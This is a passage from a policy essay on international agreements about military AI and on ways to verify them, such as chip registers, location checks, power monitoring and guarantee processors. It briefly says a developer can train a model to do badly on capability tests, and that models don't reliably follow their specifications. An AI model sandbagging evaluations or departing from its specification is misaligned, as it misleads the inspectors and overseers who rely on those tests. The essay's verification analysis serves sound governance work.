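A treaty made outside the CCW would be most useful for controlling suppliers. The Ottawa treaty forbids its members to help anyone do what it bans. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would oblige each member to stop its companies from selling cameras, chips or targeting software for these weapons, even to countries that hadn't joined. If Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were members, the clause would cover much of the equipment involved. None of the three has shown that it would join without the United States.

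Some states that want progress also oppose taking the talks outside the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate, but warned against moving the subject elsewhere because the CCW brings together states with very different interests. South Korea said rules need the participation of all the major states to work. They have a point, but a forum that includes everyone and hasn't restricted a new kind of weapon for 30 years isn't clearly better than one that includes only willing states.

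A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only part of military AI, whichever forum negotiates it. Most drafts wouldn't apply to the software that ranked targets in the Iran war, because it recommended targets to people, who approved the strikes. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI more broadly.

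### Declarations on military AI

The broader talks have produced only political declarations. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states say they will test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee its most serious uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The final version of November 2023 dropped an early version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

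The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon. An army can follow all of it and still use AI to strike a thousand targets in a day, as long as it has tested the software and a senior officer is in charge. The declaration is useful because it exposes careless states and gives armed forces that are new to AI a list of things to do.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military, known as REAIM, started at about the same time. Support has fallen since the first meeting:

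| Summit | States that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

None of these documents was binding. The United States and China refused in 2026 to make even a promise they could have broken without legal consequences. Newswav's article suggests that their absence made others hesitate. A medium-sized country that might have accepted limits alongside those two has much less reason to accept them alone.

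The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty. It requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and countries outside Europe can join. But it excludes national defence and gives members wide exceptions for national security.

### What the United States and China have said

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since no leader is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission.

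The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. An AI system analysing satellite and radar data could warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president would still decide, but human control would offer little protection if the warning was false and there was no time to check it. The statement also has no means of verification, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, wasn't part of it.

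The two governments kept talking under President Trump. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel doesn't limit weapons, but it could stop either country from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, which is valuable because both arm partly out of fear.

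Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these would be. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes the Chinese account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

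If Bessent is right, the two largest military powers have accepted something broader than anything in the Geneva mandate. But "involved" could mean as little as pressing a button, and an oral agreement that only one side has described is about the weakest kind. Bot Mutiny reports that American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the talks that same week but still wouldn't agree to a binding treaty. A useful next step would be for both governments to publish the same sentence, as they did in 2024.

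### Commitments on rivalry and human control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

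The accord could make the race between these companies a little safer, because if all six have to pay for audits, none gains much by skipping them. The accord does nothing about the race with China, whose companies haven't signed. Its deadlines also apply only to the companies, so they don't limit what the government does with AI. A few days before signing, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If he believes that, he may not want the accord to slow American companies down.

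Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India.

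The compact is still only a proposal. The G20 works by consensus and doesn't make treaties, so Burnham, like the chair in Geneva, could end up weakening the text until nobody objects. Disclosure of incidents may have the best chance, because the United States and China have already set up a channel for it. Independent checks will be harder. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Other governments may wonder why they should accept principles that Britain hasn't yet put into its own law.

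"Human control" has become the phrase that nearly every government can accept, partly because it doesn't specify which humans. A police state whose AI follows every order of its president keeps that AI fully under human control, and so does a company whose owner alone decides who may use its model. Requiring human control addresses the fear that AI will act against everyone's wishes, but it does very little to prevent domination by a few people whose AI does what they want.

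### What each commitment covers

The table includes the New Delhi summit declaration because it is the main intergovernmental text on access. "Partly" means that the commitment deals with some of the problem, even if weakly.

| Commitment | War | Rivalry | Domination | Access | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts' report (September 2026) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Geneva mandate (November 2026) | Partly, if states agree on a text | No | No | No | Binds no army; states will decide the instrument's status later |
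| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| REAIM declaration (2026) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, for members once it is in force |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| US-China remarks after Shenzhen (2026) | Partly, if Bessent is right | No | No | No | No |
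| White House accord (2026) | No | Partly, among American companies | No | No | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Partly, through human oversight | Partly, through disclosure | Partly, through independent checks | Partly, through beneficial uses | Probably not |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The only binding text in the table excludes defence. No government has signed anything that limits economic competition in AI. Provisions on access are almost entirely in a separate document from the limits on military use, so a state can endorse wide access at one meeting and refuse limits on weapons at another without anyone pointing out that both concern the same models.

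Governments that wanted a treaty can use the elements the experts agreed on without waiting until 2028. India suggested in September that states report to each other on how they apply these elements at home. A government could write the elements into its military manual, add a stricter rule on human approval than the report has, and make all of this a condition of its arms exports. If Belgium or Brazil did so, a country buying its drones would have to accept the stricter rule in a contract, even if the buyer had blocked the same rule in Geneva.

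## Checking that the promise is kept

A country that buys drones can sign a contract requiring a human to approve every attack, then ignore it. The seller will find out only if it can check. With AI, an inspector could check how much computing power exists and where, what a model was trained to do, and what people use it for. A promise to keep AI out of war is mostly about the last of these, which is the hardest to check.

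### Hardware, training and use

Chips are the easiest to check, because they come from a few factories and are hard to hide in large numbers. Training is harder, because the developer holds the records and could falsify them, and someone can retrain the finished model after the inspection. Use is the hardest, because whether the promise is kept often depends on what people do with the model's output. A model would translate a radio message the same way for an ambulance crew as for an artillery battery.

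*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well states could check several kinds of agreement, both at the time of writing and after five years of serious effort. States could already check an agreement to share chips, if the sender could tolerate some risk of misuse. They couldn't yet check rules on what data centres compute, but five years of work would probably make that possible. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the same work would improve the prospects only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons move around and armies don't want rivals inspecting them.

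Most research on checking AI agreements also leaves out small systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intrusive monitoring of ordinary computers. Its methods therefore wouldn't cover the software that steers a drone to its target, and the paper acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

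### Counting chips

An inspectorate could start with a register that tracks every advanced chip by serial number from factory to scrapyard, then check random samples. If 10 per cent of the chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that governments could introduce within about a year. It rates site visits as highly effective, but they are expensive and smugglers can prepare for them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced the real servers with dummies with serial-number stickers on them, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.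 Inspectors therefore need to read the labels and also check that the machines work.

A cheaper method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which makes it hard for another chip to answer in its place. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system, and in March a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Cheats could still reroute the signals or take over one of the servers, and the method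 works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network.

Inspectors could also tell an owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults, so an occasional request wouldn't be much of a burden.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if every chip is in the right building, an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how ready 20 hardware-related methods are, and finds that governments could already use physical inspections and basic power monitoring. Power monitoring can help because training a large model draws a lot of power for a long time. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against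 operators who try to disguise their work.

That accuracy would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, 10 of which are forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also flag about 500 permitted jobs, so only about one alarm in fifty would be real.

Researchers are trying to get more detailed evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including some made while training was hidden among ordinary user requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data that passes in and out of a group of chips. Both approaches check whether an operator has described its work truthfully, but they can't settle whether a treaty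 should allow that work.

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors use such measurements to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then compare that with the total the declared jobs needed. This could expose a large secret training run, but a small one could fall within the margin of error.

### Confirming a declared training run

Suppose a developer says it trained a model only on medical images. During training, it saved copies of the weights at regular intervals and recorded which data it used in each interval. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training on trusted chips, and checks that the results match the saved copies. If the developer faked 5 per cent of the intervals, an inspector who repeats 50 of them has a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one fake.

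The inspector might still fail to recognise the fake, because honest results can differ slightly from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to invent records that pass. The two sides also have to agree on which chips to use for the test, since the developer doesn't want its model stolen and the inspector doesn't want rigged equipment. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined and that can run the tests without exposing the model. According to Ansari, methods for proving how a model was trained still need basic development.

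Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. But states would have to accept such intrusive inspections, and fear of spying has ended many arms control talks.

An accurate training record also doesn't show what the model is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the training data too. A developer would struggle to explain why a medical model's training data included thousands of labelled photographs of missile launchers. But an army can fine-tune the model on those photographs later, which takes far less computing than the original training. The Chinese researchers who made ChatBIT used only 100,000 dialogue records for fine-tuning, far too few for these methods to detect.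 Inspectors could test the finished model's abilities instead, but a developer can train a model to do badly on tests.

### Looking for a system that nobody has declared

A state can let inspectors into its declared data centres to show that they follow the rules. But to show that it has no secret ones, it would have to open every warehouse, mine and barracks in the country, and a rival could still suspect that the inspectors had missed something.

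Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would detect 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent at secret ones. The state would build a secret site, so its chance of getting caught would be 20 per cent. The state in the earlier inspection example would still cheat, because deterring it takes a chance of at least 25 per cent.

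The best way to find secret data centres is probably to start at the chip factories, because so few factories make the chips. Even a good register of chips would have gaps. If inspectors couldn't find 2 per cent of a million H100s, the missing 20,000 could do a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for extra scrutiny, in less than five months. Chips sold before the register began would be a further problem.

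Satellites can spot construction and waste heat, but they may miss a data centre that is underwater or inside an ordinary factory. People who work on a secret project could also reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them could have reported a violation. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start soon, but they don't know how well the programmes would work. A government could choose a small, loyal team, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

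### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments could also have the rules built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that would monitor everything going in or out. This "guarantee processor" could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model, and it could block work that broke the rules. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Owners would have to install updates, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working.

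With this hardware, a developer could release a model that runs only on approved devices. A hospital could use it without showing patients' notes to the developer, and nobody could copy the model to a military base. Few other proposals offer both private access and some control over where a model goes.

The hardware doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues think making it secure enough could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters to count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If companies started now, the meters would become common between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters.

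Existing security features give little reason for confidence. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, according to Baker and colleagues. If the guarantee processors turned out to have a flaw that no update could fix, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect device couldn't detect whether its user meant to repair a software flaw or exploit it. States that can make their own chips could also leave the scheme by making some without the extra processor.

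Petrie and colleagues estimate, using a simple model, that states would stay in such a scheme if cheating gave them no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if they saw at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe without cooperation, and if they didn't think victory was much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A president who believes that the winner of the race to superintelligence gets everything would probably not meet the last condition.

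Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to write the rules. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system could invite abuse, and they suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule. That would stop one major state from dominating the others, but it wouldn't protect Kenya from all of them acting together. Smaller countries would be safer with devices that only report on the work and can't block it.

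### How a powerful state could show restraint

A state that is far ahead in AI also has to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Most of the costly signals that Patell and Guest examined are too weak to do this alone, so they suggest several practical measures that the United States could combine.

One option is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave, and then train the models to refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest doubt that this could be a guarantee. Models don't reliably follow their specifications, anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training, and a model that respects sovereignty might help build a successor that doesn't.

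The government could also limit how its own officials use AI by restricting access to models without the sovereignty safeguard, auditing their use, and telling more members of Congress about secret AI weapons programmes. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-run attack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest also worry that new rules on AI weapons could make rivals think such weapons were about to arrive.

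Another measure is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The host would then have some power over the United States, as few countries do now. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with overwhelming military power might take them back. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

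They also consider weapons that can't strike first. For instance, a missile could shut itself down inside a rival's airspace. Such a missile would be easier to build and agree on than a weapon that has to detect whether its owner is under attack. The rival would still need to know that the United States had no missiles without this shutdown mechanism.

### An agency that offers benefits in return for inspection

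Most countries couldn't carry out these checks themselves. Belfield's International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, inspect compliance, and help members gain access to AI and its benefits. Countries that refused its safeguards couldn't import the most advanced chips. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers how each of the IAEA's methods might apply to AI.

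The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes would first share safety test results and agree on standards. The agency would then check companies' published policies, monitor chips remotely, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Belfield hoped AI summits would produce these standards, but the New Delhi summit in February produced only voluntary commitments.

Some critics say that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that testing the models will provide evidence. It may, but governments that agree about the danger can still refuse to let inspectors in. Belfield also rejects the criticism that the IAEA is a failure, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Its record is more mixed than that suggests, because its inspectors missed Iraq's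 secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

Belfield's proposal also leaves out the IAEA's clause on military use. Under its statute, the IAEA must try to ensure that nobody uses its help to "further any military purpose". The proposed AI agency would instead try to prevent "unsafe or insecure" development and use. A well-tested, closely guarded targeting system could meet that standard. Drafters who want the agency to keep AI out of war would need to add a similar military clause.

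They would also have to decide who controls the agency. Its main penalty, a ban on importing chips, would be effective against Brazil but hardly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and it refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. An AI agency with the same structure would give the most influence to the countries that already lead in AI.

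Members could instead require both a majority of supplier countries and a majority of recipient countries to approve any cut-off. The country concerned could appeal to judges whom neither group could dismiss. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, but without such protections the agency would become another gatekeeper that its poorer members couldn't restrain.

### Chips for hospitals

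Suppose a country receives 1,000 advanced chips for its hospitals, installs them in a data centre, and promises not to use them for military purposes. Its army could move some of the chips to a base, use them remotely, fine-tune a model on them at night, or ask a hospital employee to run requests on its behalf.

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay checks | Chips that have left the country | Chips at a nearby base |
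| Counting and testing chips on site | Missing chips and dummies | Soldiers using the chips remotely |
| Checking the buyer's business | A buyer with obvious military links | A real hospital that helps the army |
| Comparing power use with declared work | Heavy undeclared use | Light use within the margin of error |
| Repeating parts of declared training | A false account of how a model was trained | Later fine-tuning by the army |
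| Reviewing requests and answers | Requests that are plainly about targets | Harmless-looking requests with a military purpose |
| Guarantee processors, once they exist | Work that breaks a built-in rule | What people do with permitted results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and report | Misuse by a small, loyal group |

Checks for catching smuggling between countries don't help much here. A base 30 kilometres from the data centre would pass the signal-delay test, and soldiers there could drive a chip requested for inspection to an embassy well within two days. Another check compares a customer's business with its declared use, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low even against smugglers.

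Inspectors measuring power use would catch the army only if it used a lot of computing. If their estimate of computing use could be wrong by 5 per cent, the army could use the equivalent of 50 of the 1,000 chips all month without being detected. With a model that needs eight chips per copy, it could run six copies continuously.

Reading the requests would reveal more, but many contain patients' notes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses software that would scan all requests and answers for forbidden work, so inspectors might need to read only the suspicious ones. The hospitals would still have to trust whoever runs the software, and the army could learn to word its requests so that they look medical.

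Open-weight models make the promise much harder to check. No outside host sees the requests, so the only records may be the government's own. The army can also download the same model and run it on eight chips from another supplier, while inspectors truthfully report that all 1,000 hospital chips are doing medical work.

The inspections would still limit how much AI the army could use. With eight chips it can run one copy of the model, but with all 1,000 it could run 125. This limit matters for reading huge volumes of intercepted messages, but hardly at all for a drone that runs a tiny model on its own chip. The supplier can't know what AI the army runs elsewhere, so it should promise only that the army won't use these particular chips.

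The agreement should also set out what happens after a violation. If the supplier finds the army using 50 chips and switches off all 1,000, patients suffer for what the army did. Baker and colleagues suggest gradually tougher responses, starting with a request for an explanation. Before any shutdown, the supplier and the government could hand the data centre to a body run jointly with neighbouring countries. Harack and colleagues find that shared projects of this kind are already easy to check, because the members can see how their resources are used. The hospitals would keep their service, and the army would have to get past administrators it doesn't command to use the chips.
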